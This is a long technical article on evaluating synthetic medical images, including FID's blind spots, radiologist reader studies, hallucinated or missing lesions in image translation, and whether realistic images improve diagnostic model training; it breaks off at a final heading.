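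The objection is clearly right in principle, but the evidence that the nodule generator had mode collapse is weak. Yamamoto and Higaki suspect it because about 40% of the radiomic features, such as coarseness, differed significantly between real and synthetic nodules. But the test used detects any difference in distribution, including a shift in the average with no loss of variety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe some of the unconvincing nodules as rectangular or uniformly bright, and these flaws could also have caused the differences. Their claim that the other 62% of features matched has the same weakness as the 20-image test, because a feature may differ even when the test finds no significant difference.

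Yamamoto and Higaki recommend adding several scores, including the Inception Score, FID and BRISQUE. BRISQUE estimates how natural a single image looks, so it can't detect missing variety across a set. It also performed poorly in Higaki and colleagues' own heart study, where the blurred fakes scored 32.3 and the real maps 49.9, even though a lower score is supposed to mean a more natural image. Coverage would address their objection more directly.

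Radiologists could also judge variety if researchers showed them a grid of 25 real pneumothorax cases beside a grid of 25 synthetic ones, instead of single images, and asked which grid was more repetitive. A radiologist might quickly notice that every synthetic collapse is on the left. Radiologists would still not detect that a rare type was missing, since a type of collapse that makes up 1% of cases will be absent from most grids of 25 real images too.

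### Asking readers why

Unlike a realism score, a radiologist can explain what is wrong with an image. Park and colleagues selected the 24 synthetic CT images that most readers had recognised as fake, and two radiologists listed 34 implausible features in them. Blood vessels accounted for 24 of the 34 features, most often liver vessels with an odd course, width or outline. Most of the others involved organs that move, such as the stomach and the heart. Readers caught 77% of the fakes from the region where the chest meets the abdomen, a far higher share than in other regions, so developers could start by improving images of that region.

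These explanations also helped readers catch other synthetic images. After studying examples of such features, the two most experienced readers caught 62% of the synthetic images in the test set, up from 47%, while accepting about the same share of real ones (72% before and 73% after). Their d′ rose from about 0.5 to 0.9, so they had become better at telling synthetic images from real ones, not just more suspicious. However, they had seen the same test images before, which may account for part of the gain.

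Other studies report different signs that an image is synthetic. Jang and colleagues describe broken lines along the ribs, blood vessels and edges of the lungs. RSNA quotes Tordjman describing bones that are too smooth, spines that are too straight and fractures that often cross only one side of the bone. In the study by Woodland and colleagues, a radiologist noticed mistakes in the medical devices shown in the images.

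Only some of the flaws that expose a synthetic image matter medically. A slight blur in the colours may expose a fake without affecting the diagnosis, while a fracture that crosses only one side of the bone could teach a trainee the wrong pattern. The share of fakes that readers identify doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of flaw. Wang and colleagues didn't record the readers' reasons, so they can only guess why synthetic images of pneumothorax were the easiest to identify.

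The hospital could ask a radiologist to write down a diagnosis for each image without seeing its intended label, mark the edge of any collapsed lung and any chest drain, and only then say whether the image looked synthetic and why. Radiologists may not always know what made them suspicious, so a second radiologist should check the marked features. The hospital might still use an image for training if the only complaint is that the grain looks too even, but it should leave the image out if the edge of the collapsed lung stops halfway down the chest.

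## Which clinically important errors do the scores miss?

Most realism scores average over a whole image or set of images, so an error in a few pixels or patients may hardly affect them. For example, a score may barely change if the edge of a collapsed lung is wrong, though a radiologist tracing that edge would probably notice. Deo and colleagues tested such scores on brain MRI scans with tumours and on MR angiograms, which highlight blood vessels. They first damaged real scans in known ways, then examined scans from three kinds of generator. In both cases, they compared 19 values from common scores, including FID, KID, precision and recall, with how well an existing model could outline the tumours or vessels.

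### Blurred tumours

Surgeons and radiotherapy planners need to know where a tumour ends. Deo and colleagues took real scans with known tumour outlines and blurred only the pixels near the edge, at three strengths. In another test, they left the edge alone and added a false pattern of brightness inside the tumour. They report that nearly all the scores barely changed in either test, but the estimated quality of a segmentation model's tumour outlines fell steadily.

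| Strength of the change | Blurred edge | False brightness inside |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| 1 | 0.932 | 0.934 |
| 2 | 0.893 | 0.902 |
| 3 | 0.845 | 0.881 |

These figures are predicted Dice scores. A Dice score is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 means perfect overlap. Calculating it requires a correct outline, which doesn't exist for a synthetic patient, so the researchers trained a second network to predict the score from an image and the model's outline. They trained this network on real scans by distorting the outlines in various ways and calculating the true Dice score of each.

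The second network learned only from undamaged scans, so it might give a blurred tumour a lower score because the image looks unfamiliar. The generated scans had no correct outlines, but the blurred scans were real and had known outlines, so the researchers could have measured the Dice score directly in this test. The steady fall makes a real effect likely, though its size is uncertain.

The study's heat map can't show how little FID changed. It appears to rescale each row by how much the 19 values differ from one another, and one of them, the Ct score (from a test for copied data), changed so much more than the rest that the others all appear as nearly the same small number. The claim that the other scores barely moved therefore rests on the raw values. It is plausible, since the blur affected only a thin band of pixels.

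Scoring the tumour by itself checks for this kind of error directly. *Exploiting Completeness Perception with Diffusion Transformer for Unified 3D MRI Synthesis* (2026) does this for synthetic MRI scans that have real counterparts. The researchers calculated the error only inside the tumour, then ran a fixed segmentation model and measured how closely its outlines matched the correct ones, using Dice scores.

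### Errors that improve the distances

Some serious faults improved the scores. When Deo and colleagues replaced up to 45% of a set of scans with exact copies of training scans, FID and KID improved, but Authenticity, the score for detecting copies, fell sharply. A developer who sees both changes should suspect copying. Repeating scans within the set was harder to detect because most scores hardly changed, including the Vendi score, which is supposed to measure variety.

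FID and KID also improved when the researchers removed everyone who had neither posterior communicating artery. These arteries connect the front and back of the brain's blood supply. In the study's angiograms, about 40% of people had both, 40% had one and 20% had neither. Recall was a better indicator that this last group was missing.

The segmentation check missed these faults too, along with several others.

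| Change to the angiograms or MRI scans | Predicted Dice score (0.907 before the change) |
|---|---|
| 45% copies of training scans | 0.909 |
| 45% repeats within the set | 0.912 |
| Rarest artery pattern removed | 0.904 |
| 90% of scans from one scanner instead of 50% | 0.904 or 0.901, depending on the scanner |
| False contrast between grey and white matter | 0.908 |

Segmentation scores can miss an absent anatomy mostly because they are averages. If a model outlines vessels about equally well in all three groups of patients, its average score will be about the same whichever group is missing. False contrast between grey and white matter may not affect a model that looks for vessels, but it could seriously mislead one that looks for white matter disease. A good segmentation result therefore supports using the images only for that task. Counting how many generated scans show each artery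 pattern directly checks for a missing anatomy.

Even when a score detects a fault, it may not show how much the fault matters. FID reacted strongly to both Gaussian noise and Rician noise, the kind that MRI scanners produce. At the highest noise levels, the predicted Dice score fell from 0.907 to 0.80 with Gaussian noise but to 0.45 with Rician noise.

### A GAN beats a VAE, then loses

Deo and colleagues also compared a GAN, a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild them, then makes new images from new codes. For angiograms, the GAN did better than the VAE on several distance scores, but the predicted Dice score was only 0.67 for the GAN's images, compared with 0.86 for the VAE's and 0.91 for the diffusion model's. For tumour scans, the predicted Dice score was 0.78 for the diffusion model and 0.56 for the GAN. Precision,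 recall, density and coverage were close to zero for every generator, so they didn't help in choosing between them.

A developer who chose by distance could therefore have picked the GAN over the VAE, even though the model could barely follow the vessels in the GAN's images. However, a high predicted Dice score means only that the outline fits the vessels in the picture. A generator that drew a few thick, simple vessels might score very well because they would be easy to outline. The result is strong evidence that the two kinds of evaluation can disagree, but weaker evidence that the VAE's anatomy was more accurate. It also doesn't show which images would be best for training a new model, because the researchers only ran existing models on them.

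Deo and colleagues conclude that neither kind of evaluation is enough alone. They studied two collections of brain scans and one type of task, so the exact pattern may differ elsewhere. In the earlier pneumothorax example, losing a rare disease barely changed FID. The same problem applies to any kind of scan, and a harmless change can even affect FID more than that loss does.

### A disease in 1% of patients

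Suppose that one feature has a standard deviation of 1 in healthy patients and in patients with a rare disease, but its mean is 3 units higher in the diseased ones. If 1% of patients have the disease, the feature has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of about 1.044 in the full set. A generator that leaves out every diseased patient produces a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The Fréchet distance for this feature is then:

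0.03² + 0.044² ≈ 0.003

A second generator might include the disease correctly but make every image slightly brighter, which raises the feature by 0.1. The standard deviation doesn't change, so the distance is 0.1² = 0.01. This harmless change increases the distance more than three times as much as losing the disease does, so a developer who chose the generator with the lower distance would choose the one that never shows the disease. Losing the disease would increase the distance as much as the extra brightness only if the disease affected about 2% of patients.

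Counting cases is a much better check. If a disease affects 1% of patients, a random set of 300 images will contain no cases only about 5% of the time. A radiologist who finds none in 300 generated images therefore has good reason to suspect that the disease is too rare or missing. A classifier can search more images, but its false alarms may hide the missing cases. If it catches 90% of cases and correctly clears 90% of other images, it would flag about 1,080 of 10,000 images if the disease were present at the right rate, and 1,000 if it were absent. So a radiologist should look at a sample of the flagged images.

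### Simulated images with known answers

Researchers using real scans can rarely be sure how common each kind of anatomy should be. Kelkar, Gotsis and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Assessing the ability of generative adversarial networks* by training StyleGAN2, a GAN, on simulated images whose statistics they could control.

One set consisted of 130,000 slices through 1,000 digital breasts, made with FDA software. The software produces four breast types that radiologists distinguish by their proportions of fat and glandular tissue. These proportions affect both the risk of cancer and how well a mammogram can reveal it. Fat and glandular tissue have clearly different pixel values in these images, so a program can count the pixels of each.

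When the researchers plotted the ratio of fat to glandular tissue, the simulated images formed separate peaks for the four breast types. Several of these peaks were missing or misplaced for the GAN's images. FID stabilized during training even though the error in the ratio continued to fluctuate. The generated images looked convincing, apart from some broken ligaments.

In another test, the researchers blurred half of a set of mammogram-like textures to imitate a worse scanner. A GAN trained on the full set failed to reproduce the coarseness and complexity of the blurred half, but its FID was similar to that of GANs trained on a single kind of texture.

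A third test used ultrasound speckle, the grainy pattern that tissue produces on an ultrasound image. Kelkar and colleagues measured the speckle's signal-to-noise ratio because researchers use it to distinguish kinds of tissue. A rare type of speckle made up 5% of the training images, and the GAN failed to reproduce its peak in the distribution of this ratio. But when Kelkar and colleagues reduced the difference between the real and generated distributions to one number, this mixture had the best result of all, probably because a 5% class has little effect on the total. The medical measure was therefore more misleading than FID, which was among the worst for this mixture. The missing peak was visible only when they plotted the full distribution on a logarithmic scale.

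The same group tested GANs on simulated blood vessels in *Evaluating Procedures for Establishing Generative Adversarial Network-based Stochastic Image Models*. Half the images showed an aneurysm, a bulge in the vessel wall. The bulges averaged 23, 27 or 33 pixels wide in three sets of images, compared with 20 pixels for a normal vessel. The three GANs had about the same FID, but the generated widths matched the simulated ones less well as the aneurysms got larger. The GANs produced roughly the right share of aneurysms, so these errors were milder than the missing breast types.

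Both studies used StyleGAN2 and simulated images, so they can't show how often a generator trained on patient images would make the same mistakes. They do show that FID can look normal when such mistakes occur. Measuring the important quantity in every image and plotting the whole distribution checks for these mistakes directly, as Tam and Engelhardt did with heart and lung ratios.

### Labels that don't match the image

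A realistic image can still show the wrong disease. *CRAFT* (2026) describes a generated chest X-ray that was labelled "pneumonia" but showed no clear area of fluid-filled lung and no air bronchograms, the dark branching airways that often stand out against such an area. The generator had already had extra training to improve its clinical accuracy.

*Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (Schuit, Parra and Besa, 2025) tested realism and label agreement separately. Three readers with very different levels of experience viewed 160 real chest radiographs, 160 from StyleGAN2 and 160 from the diffusion model RoentGen. When shown images in side-by-side pairs, the readers chose one as synthetic only about 58% of the time. They were right in 50.4% of those cases, which is close to chance, so the images were very realistic by this test.

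The readers then saw each image with its label and said whether the label was correct. For each of four findings, about half the images were supposed to show it. The table gives the share of judgements in which readers thought the finding was present, first for images labelled as having it and then for images labelled as free of it. For a good generator, the first number should be high and the second low.

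| Finding | Real images | StyleGAN2 | RoentGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung | 70% / 5% | 61% / 2% | 83% / 2% |
| Enlarged heart | 85% / 30% | 93% / 20% | 100% / 47% |
| Partly collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 48% / 37% | 40% / 21% | 92% / 78% |
| Lung opacity | 42% / 7% | 7% / 7% | 27% / 38% |

Both generators handled fluid well, but their labels were almost useless for lung opacity, a hazy or white area in the lung. Readers saw an opacity in 7% of StyleGAN2's images whether or not the generator was supposed to draw one. They saw opacities in RoentGen's images more often when the prompt said "No lung opacity" than when it asked for one. Readers found atelectasis in 92% of the RoentGen images that should have had it, but also in 78% of those that should not have, so both rates are needed to judge a label.

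The images were only 256 by 256 pixels, which probably explains why readers missed most of the real opacities. Schuit and colleagues also used only one wording for RoentGen's prompts, and each percentage comes from about 20 images. The percentages are therefore rough, but the comparison with real images makes it unlikely that low resolution was the only problem.

Radiologists can check synthetic images directly by diagnosing them, mixed with real ones, without seeing the labels. A classifier can do this faster. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* reports how closely a classifier's disease scores for synthetic images correlated with its scores for real ones. But correlation can miss a consistent error, so developers should also compare the scores themselves. If every synthetic image showed milder disease than it should and received exactly half the correct score, the correlation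 would still be perfect.

Before using a classifier to check its pneumothorax labels, the hospital should test it on real patients without chest drains.

### Tumours added and removed in translation

A mismatch is more dangerous in image translation, because the image belongs to a real patient. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) showed how a translator can add a tumour to a scan of a healthy brain or remove one from a patient's scan.

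One study used CycleGAN, which can learn from unpaired scans, to turn one type of MRI scan, FLAIR, into another, T1. The training rewards T1 images that look, as a group, like real T1 scans, and requires a second network to recover the original FLAIR scan from the result. Neither condition guarantees that a tumour will remain in place. The first network can erase the tumour and encode, elsewhere in the image, the information the second network needs to restore it.

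The researchers kept the share of FLAIR training slices with tumours at 50% and varied the share of T1 training slices with tumours from 0% to 100%. They then translated 300 new slices and ran a tumour classifier on the results. As the share in the T1 training set rose, the classifier labelled more of the translated slices as having tumours. The translator removed tumours from patients' images when no T1 training slices had them, and added tumours to images of healthy brains when all of them did.

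The experiment also tested two methods trained on matched pairs of scans. The GAN gave more stable diagnoses, and a network trained only to reduce pixel error was the most consistent. Even that network failed on tumours when its training scans contained none. The classifier was only 80% accurate and the tumours were simulated, so the experiment is better evidence of what causes these errors than of how often they occur. Cohen and colleagues call their main example a caricature.

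Any score that compares sets of images has the same problem. If the reference set contains more tumours than the images being translated, a program could achieve a lower (better) FID by hallucinating tumours in images of healthy people.

Paired scores can miss such errors too. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) planted false anatomy in restored brain MRI scans, altering one to three patches per scan, each covering less than 1% of the image. Inside the patches, the overlap between the true and apparent tissue types fell from 0.86 to about 0.36, but FID rose only from 0.32 to between 0.36 and 0.43. Rotating the tissue inside patches lowered the overlap to 0.39 but left FID at 0.32. Two experts who tried to pick out the scans with planted errors were right 50.5% of the time.

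The researchers also had the true scans, so they could test whether paired scores separated the altered images from ordinary restorations. For errors that contradicted the original measurements, the AUC was 0.59 for PSNR, 0.52 for SSIM and 0.51 for LPIPS, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For errors that fitted the measurements, it was 0.51 for PSNR, 0.50 for LPIPS and 0.40 for SSIM, which means SSIM tended to give these altered images better scores than correct ones.

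These two kinds of error need different checks. If a false structure contradicts the measurements, a developer can detect the mismatch by simulating the scan again from the restored image. If the structure fits the measurements, the developer needs a true image or outside medical knowledge. Kim and colleagues also propose a score called SHAFE, which compares features patch by patch and gives the worst patches the most weight. When tested against experts' labels of whether each of 300 real restorations contained a hallucination, its best version had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.58 for PSNR. Such labels are uncertain, though. In an earlier exercise, two experts who marked the false regions had a kappa of only 0.30.

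*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) describes another patch-based method, which compares each small region of an image with its real counterpart at several levels of detail. It flags regions where the two agree too poorly, using a threshold that developers can set from hallucinations confirmed by experts. A radiologist can then inspect the flagged regions, which makes the method more useful for finding hallucinations than a single score for the whole image.

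### Lesions that disappear

Checking synthetic images for false structures doesn't reveal whether real ones are missing. Zormpas-Petridis, Kalantar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating synthetic CEM from low-energy images using deep learning*, trained a CycleGAN to imitate contrast-enhanced mammograms, in which injected iodine makes many tumours stand out. Three radiologists reported no hallucinations in the synthetic images of 40 patients. Yet they detected only 72.1% of the breasts with lesions on the synthetic images (80 of 111 readings), compared with 87.4% on the real ones (97 of 111).

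The study's similarity figures did not reveal this. For each patient, the researchers measured how much the real contrast image differed from the ordinary mammogram, and how much the synthetic one did. The two amounts had a correlation of 0.99 across patients, but they could correlate perfectly even if the real and synthetic images differed from the mammogram in different places.

*Can AI Detect What Is Not Injected?* (Heidarikahkesh, Schreiter and colleagues, 2026) checked synthetic contrast images from breast MRI lesion by lesion. The images had an average SSIM of about 0.84. A detection model trained on real contrast scans found 63 of 69 cancers on the real images and 58 on the synthetic ones. It found seven cancers only on the real images and two only on the synthetic ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test was also lenient, since any overlap with the tumour counted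 as a detection. Still, unlike an average SSIM, it shows which patients' cancers became harder to find.

Sometimes the missing information was never in the original scan. *WFM* (2026) reports synthetic brain scans with too little detail in the core of a tumour. Contrast agent leaks into a brain tumour where the barrier around the blood vessels has broken down, and an MRI scan without contrast can't show this. A generator can only estimate this leakage from other signs, so a more realistic image wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

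### Patient subgroups

A generator may work well for most patients and poorly for a smaller group. Suppose 10% of the hospital's radiographs are of children, and the generator reproduces the other images accurately but shifts one feature by 0.5 standard deviations in the children's images. The Fréchet distance for that feature is 0.25 among the children but only about 0.003 across the whole set.

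The direct check is to calculate the score separately for each demographic group. *FairGen* (2026) reports that, for generated skin images, the variance of FID between groups was 862 for a baseline generator and 317 for a new one. The standard deviations are therefore about 29 and 18 FID points, so large differences between groups remained with the new generator. Low variance alone doesn't show that a generator works well, because one that was equally bad for every group would have a variance of zero.

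FID depends on sample size, so the hospital should use the same number of images for every group and calculate a separate real-to-real baseline for each. This is difficult for combinations such as older women of a particular ethnicity, because there may be too few real patients to calculate a reliable distance. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) tests combinations that the generator never saw in training. For such combinations, radiologists or classifiers have to check the images more directly.

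Developers also cannot assume that a generated image shows the kind of patient they requested. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), the generator had a 35% better FID than a baseline, and a classifier identified COVID-19 in its images with an AUC of at least 0.99. A separate classifier agreed with the requested sex about 85% of the time, but with the requested age group only 33% to 37% of the time. Guessing among the five age groups would give 20%. Some of these errors may come from the age classifier, so developers need to know its accuracy on real radiographs. But if the generator causes them, a synthetic set requested in equal numbers for each age group could still contain very few images that look like the oldest patients.

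### Gaps between slices

CT and MRI scans are stacks of slices, and a stack can be wrong even if every slice looks right. FID computed on individual slices can't detect this, because it treats the slices as an unordered set. Shuffling the slices within every synthetic scan would make blood vessels jump from place to place but leave the FID unchanged.

In *Volumetric Conditioning Module to Control Pretrained Diffusion Models for 3D Medical Images* (2024), one set of generated brain MRI scans had a better slice-by-slice FID than scans from an established generator, but a three-dimensional FID showed that the set was far from real scans. A three-dimensional feature extractor processes the whole stack at once, so it can respond to the order of the slices.

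If a real counterpart exists, developers can check continuity by comparing the change from each slice to the next. *MedVTok* (2026) uses this idea in training. For slice k of the real scan x and the generated scan x̂, the error in one step is

| (x̂ₖ₊₁ − x̂ₖ) − (xₖ₊₁ − xₖ) |

averaged over the slice. Suppose that every slice is 0.02 too bright. The step error is zero, because the change from slice to slice is still correct. If the slices are alternately 0.02 too bright and 0.02 too dark, the average pixel error is the same as before, but the step error is 0.04. A radiologist looking at the stack from the side would see stripes.

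*DRIFT* (2026) applies a similar measure to brain MRI and describes a competing method whose slices look plausible but change incorrectly from one to the next. *Efficient Factorized Volume Synthesis with Lifted Inter-Slice Feature Trajectories* (2026) also calculates SSIM from the front, the side and above, so that faults between slices show up within an image. When a program fills in missing slices, the joins with the original scan need their own check. *SliceBridge* (2026) measures the step error at these joins separately from the error inside the repaired section, and compares the volumes of brain regions with those in the undamaged scan.

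An entirely synthetic scan has no matching real scan, so developers can only compare the typical change between its adjacent slices with that in real scans. Too little change is also a fault, since a generator could make a perfectly smooth stack by repeating one slice. A radiologist should therefore scroll through some of the scans and follow a few vessels from end to end.

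## Do more realistic images train better medical models?

Researchers can directly test how useful synthetic images are for training by training a model with them and testing it on images from real patients. In the strictest version, called "train on synthetic, test on real", the model trains only on generated images. More often, researchers add synthetic images to a real training set, since a hospital that has real images would normally use them.

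For its pneumothorax detector, the hospital would train the same network on at least three datasets: real radiographs alone, real radiographs with ordinary augmentation, and real radiographs with synthetic ones added. Ordinary augmentation makes altered copies of real images, such as by rotating them slightly or changing the contrast. This takes almost no effort, so synthetic images that help no more than augmentation does are hardly worth generating. A fourth detector, trained on synthetic images alone, would be useful if the hospital wanted to share those images in place of its patients' own.

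### ImageNet without photographs

In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) applied the strict version to ImageNet. They replaced every training photograph with a generated image of the same category, trained a standard classifier on the generated images and tested it on real photographs. They credit the idea to earlier groups, including one that used it for medical data.

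| Training images | FID | First guess correct | Correct category in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 2.47 | 73.1% | 91.5% |
| BigGAN-deep (a GAN) | 11.78 | 42.7% | 65.9% |
| VQ-VAE-2 (a type of VAE) | 38.05 | 54.8% | 77.6% |

BigGAN-deep had a much better FID than VQ-VAE-2, but its images trained a much worse classifier. In four categories, including balloons and spatulas, that classifier recognised none of the real photographs. Developers can therefore use this test of training on generated images and classifying real ones to find categories a generator has failed to learn, which they can't identify from FID's single overall score.

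Ravuri and Vinyals also used VQ-VAE-2 to compress and reconstruct real photographs. The reconstructions looked almost identical to the originals, and a classifier trained on them had the correct category in its top five guesses 89.5% of the time. A classifier trained on images from one BigGAN-deep setting managed only 63.0%, even though the reconstructions had a worse FID (8.69) than the BigGAN-deep images (7.42).

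The order changed when synthetic images supplemented the real photographs instead of replacing them. The only images that helped came from BigGAN-deep settings that produce little variety, and they raised top-five accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. On their own, images from such settings had trained some of the worst classifiers. This is probably because the real photographs already supply the variety, so the quality of each added image matters more. A hospital that wants to enlarge its training set therefore shouldn't choose a generator by how well its images train a model on their own.

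### What makes the comparison fair

The hospital has to set its test patients aside before it trains the generator, because synthetic images could otherwise reproduce those patients' anatomy in the detector's training data. The detector trained on real images alone should also be trained on every real image used to train the generator. In the chest radiograph benchmark by Dutt and colleagues, adding 20,000 synthetic images to 20,000 real ones improved the classifier, but most of the generators had been trained on 237,388 real radiographs. The gain shows that a generator can pass on useful information from the other radiographs. It doesn't show that synthetic images would help a hospital that already trains on all its real images, because the benchmark didn't include a classifier trained on all 237,388.

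Training time needs to match too, because if both detectors make 20 passes through their data, the one with twice as many images gets twice as many updates. Dutt and colleagues report that their results had levelled off by the 20th pass, so the extra updates probably don't explain their gain, but the safest approach is to give both detectors the same number of updates.

Researchers also need to train each model several times, because a network starts from random values and finishes slightly differently each time. Suppose a detector's AUC has a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs. Two runs of the same method would differ by at least 0.02 about 16% of the time. Averaging ten runs of each method would make such a gap very unlikely to arise by chance.

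The choice of real patients can matter even more. In *Diffusion-Based Tumor Inpainting for Renal Segmentation under Clinical Data Scarcity* (2026), Sedykh, Ussanov and colleagues trained models to outline kidney tumours on CT with only four real tumour scans, and repeated this with ten random sets of four. With the same method of adding synthetic tumours, the Dice score ranged from 0.733 to 0.923 depending on the set. Repeated training also doesn't make up for a small test set. If the hospital holds out 20 pneumothorax patients and the detector finds 80% of them, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way.

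Finally, the hospital should test the detector on patients from another hospital, since a detector can learn quirks of one hospital's images. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh, 2026) describes earlier work in which synthetic skin images helped on test sets that differed from the training data but not on the standard test set. Testing only on the hospital's own patients can therefore hide a benefit of synthetic images as well as exaggerate one.

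### Glaucoma and retinal layers

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, compared FID with this direct test on two kinds of retinal image. The first was colour photographs of the back of the eye. The training set had 78,537 photographs without glaucoma that needed referral and 2,616 with it, so they added 75,921 synthetic glaucoma photographs to even out the classes. They generated ten sets of synthetic photographs at successive stages of training StyleGAN3, and seven with a diffusion model that used between 5 and 250 denoising steps. They then trained two kinds of classifier on the real photographs combined with each synthetic set.

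The second kind was optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to image cross-sections of the retina. Wu and colleagues had only 50 scans for training and 50 for testing. They generated 200 scans with matching outlines at each of seven diffusion settings, then used them to train two models to outline the retinal layers.

In both experiments, they ranked the sets by FID and by how well the models trained with them performed. The table converts their rank correlations into the share of pairs of sets in which the one with the better FID also produced the better models.

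| Generator | Sets of images | Pairs in which the better FID won |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3, retinal photographs | 10 | 7 of 45 |
| Diffusion model, retinal photographs | 7 | 13 of 21 |
| Diffusion model, OCT | 7 | 12 of 21 |

For StyleGAN3, classifiers usually performed better when trained on the set with the worse FID, even though the FIDs ranged from 176 to 17. Six other scores, including KID, CMMD and a distance based on a network trained on retinal images, gave similar results. The scores mostly ranked the images alike, so using a different one would not have helped.

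The StyleGAN3 result is statistically significant, but all ten sets appear to come from one training run, so it may reflect something else that changed during training, such as a loss of variety. Every synthetic photograph was labelled "glaucoma", so a classifier could also have learned to treat traces of the generator as a sign of disease. Wu and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, but they mention reduced variety, too few difficult cases and imperfect labels as possibilities.

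The diffusion results are much weaker evidence. With seven sets, FID would have had to rank at least 18 of the 21 pairs correctly to be significantly better than guessing, so even a fairly useful score could have missed that threshold. The study is a good reason not to use FID to choose a StyleGAN3 model for this task, but it doesn't show that FID is uninformative for every generator.

### The letter R

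Xing, Nan and colleagues (2023), in *The Beauty or the Beast*, reported an earlier case in which less realistic images helped more. They trained three generators on chest X-rays of young children and used the generated images to help a classifier recognise pneumonia. Most of the healthy children's X-rays had a letter R in about the same place, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the lettering cropped out. The classifier trained on cropped real images alone was 83.5% accurate.

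| Added to the cropped real images | FID | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 images | 14 | +1.4 |
| Latent diffusion images | 39 | +8.0 |
| VQ-VAE-2 images | 82 | +1.6 |
| Ordinary augmentation | – | +6.4 |

The latent diffusion images helped far more than StyleGAN2's, even though their FID was nearly three times as high and two human experts identified 80% of them as fake. However, their advantage over ordinary augmentation was only 1.6 points, or 10 of the 624 test images, and the researchers used only 16 images to choose the best version of each classifier. The study is therefore stronger evidence against choosing images by FID than for choosing diffusion over simple rotations and flips.

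Xing and colleagues' results on microscope images of tissue were closer to what one would expect. The diffusion model had a better FID than StyleGAN2 (63 against 82) and produced a larger gain (3.6 points against 0.1). Ordinary augmentation produced a gain of 4.1 points, slightly more than the diffusion model.

The lettering had its largest effect in another test, where the researchers trained a classifier on synthetic X-rays and then adjusted only its last layer on real ones. Before cropping, the classifier first trained on StyleGAN2's images was 1.8 points more accurate than one trained on real images, but after cropping it was 13.3 points less accurate. StyleGAN2 had reproduced the R, so the classifier could identify healthy children by the letter. The diffusion model did not draw the R properly, and its classifier stayed within one point of the real-image result before and after cropping.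 Chest drains could mislead the hospital's detector in the same way.

In a second 2023 paper, on a large collection of chest radiographs, Xing and colleagues found no significant correlation between the fidelity, variety or privacy of synthetic images and how much they helped. One StyleGAN2 setting produced chests that all looked alike, yet its images still improved detection of fluid around the lung. Its images with and without fluid differed mainly at the bottom of the lungs, where fluid collects, which made the difference easier to learn. More varied images worked better when the researchers reused the classifier's features to diagnose pneumonia in children.

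### When closer images do help

The clearest medical evidence in favour of FID comes from OCT scans of people with diabetes. In *Efficacy of Image Similarity as a Metric*, Wallace, Heng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to outline fluid in the retina, using 650 real scans and various sets of synthetic ones. They repeated the training at least 30 times for each result, far more than most studies do. Synthetic scans with a high FID barely helped, however many they added. Scans with a moderate FID helped at first, but the benefit faded once the training set passed about 1,000 images. The scans with the lowest FID gave the largest and most lasting improvement.

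A second experiment complicates this conclusion. Wallace and colleagues compared many sets of generated images and found that the gain fitted a curve that rises as FID falls, reaches a peak and then drops. The fitted peak lies at an FID of between 93 and 109, with a gain of 0.04 to 0.06 in the Dice score. Some sets had lower FIDs, including one at 57.5, so by this curve the sets closest to real images did not give the largest gain. The researchers suspect that the generator memorised some of its small training set, which would make its closest images less informative. The curve is uncertain, though, because when they added relatively few images, the data favoured it over a flat line by only about 5 to 1. They also took their test scans from the same collection as their training scans.

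*From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (2026) compares two versions of one diffusion model, each of which generated 100,000 scans with the same mix of diseases. A classifier trained on scans from the version with an FID of 41 had an average F1 score of 0.47, against 0.43 for the version with an FID of 73. A classifier trained on real scans scored 0.72, so the lower FID closed only a small part of the gap. Images that worked better as training data also tended to have a lower Fréchet Radiomic Distance, but the correlation was only moderate.

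In Dutt and colleagues' benchmark, the value of realism depended on the task, as Sana and Stable Diffusion 1.4 showed earlier. The table adds four more of the 11 generators. Prompt match is a separate network's estimate of how well the images fit their text prompts, and higher is better.

| Images added to the real ones | FID-type distance | Prompt match | Disease classifier, AUC | Collarbone outlines, Dice |
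|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.73 | 0.669 |
| Sana | 54 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.667 |
| PixArt-Sigma | 60 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.671 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 91 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.612 |
| Flux.1 | 122 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.562 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 125 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.593 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 195 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.537 |

The FID-type distance ranked the 11 generators' outlining results very well, with a rank correlation of about 0.92, but the correlation was only about 0.34 for classification. (Dutt and colleagues report 0.78 for outlining and 0.77 for classification, but the ranks they used don't match their own results.) Even for outlining, the main benefit of greater realism was avoiding harm. The best images raised the Dice score by only 0.002 when the researchers added 3,000 of them, and by 0.010 when they added 7,000.

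Realism also mattered when they trained a model to write radiology reports. One score measured how well the findings in its reports matched those of radiologists. It rose from 0.21 to 0.26 with Sana's images, but fell to 0.19 with images from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Prompt match predicted the classification results much better than realism did. The five generators with the highest match raised the AUC to 0.76, the next three raised it to 0.75, and the last three didn't raise it. This pattern comes from only 11 generators, and Dutt and colleagues didn't set out to test it, but it makes sense because a classifier learns from the label on each image. An image that shows a different disease from its label can make the classifier worse, however real it looks.

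### Why realism and benefit separate

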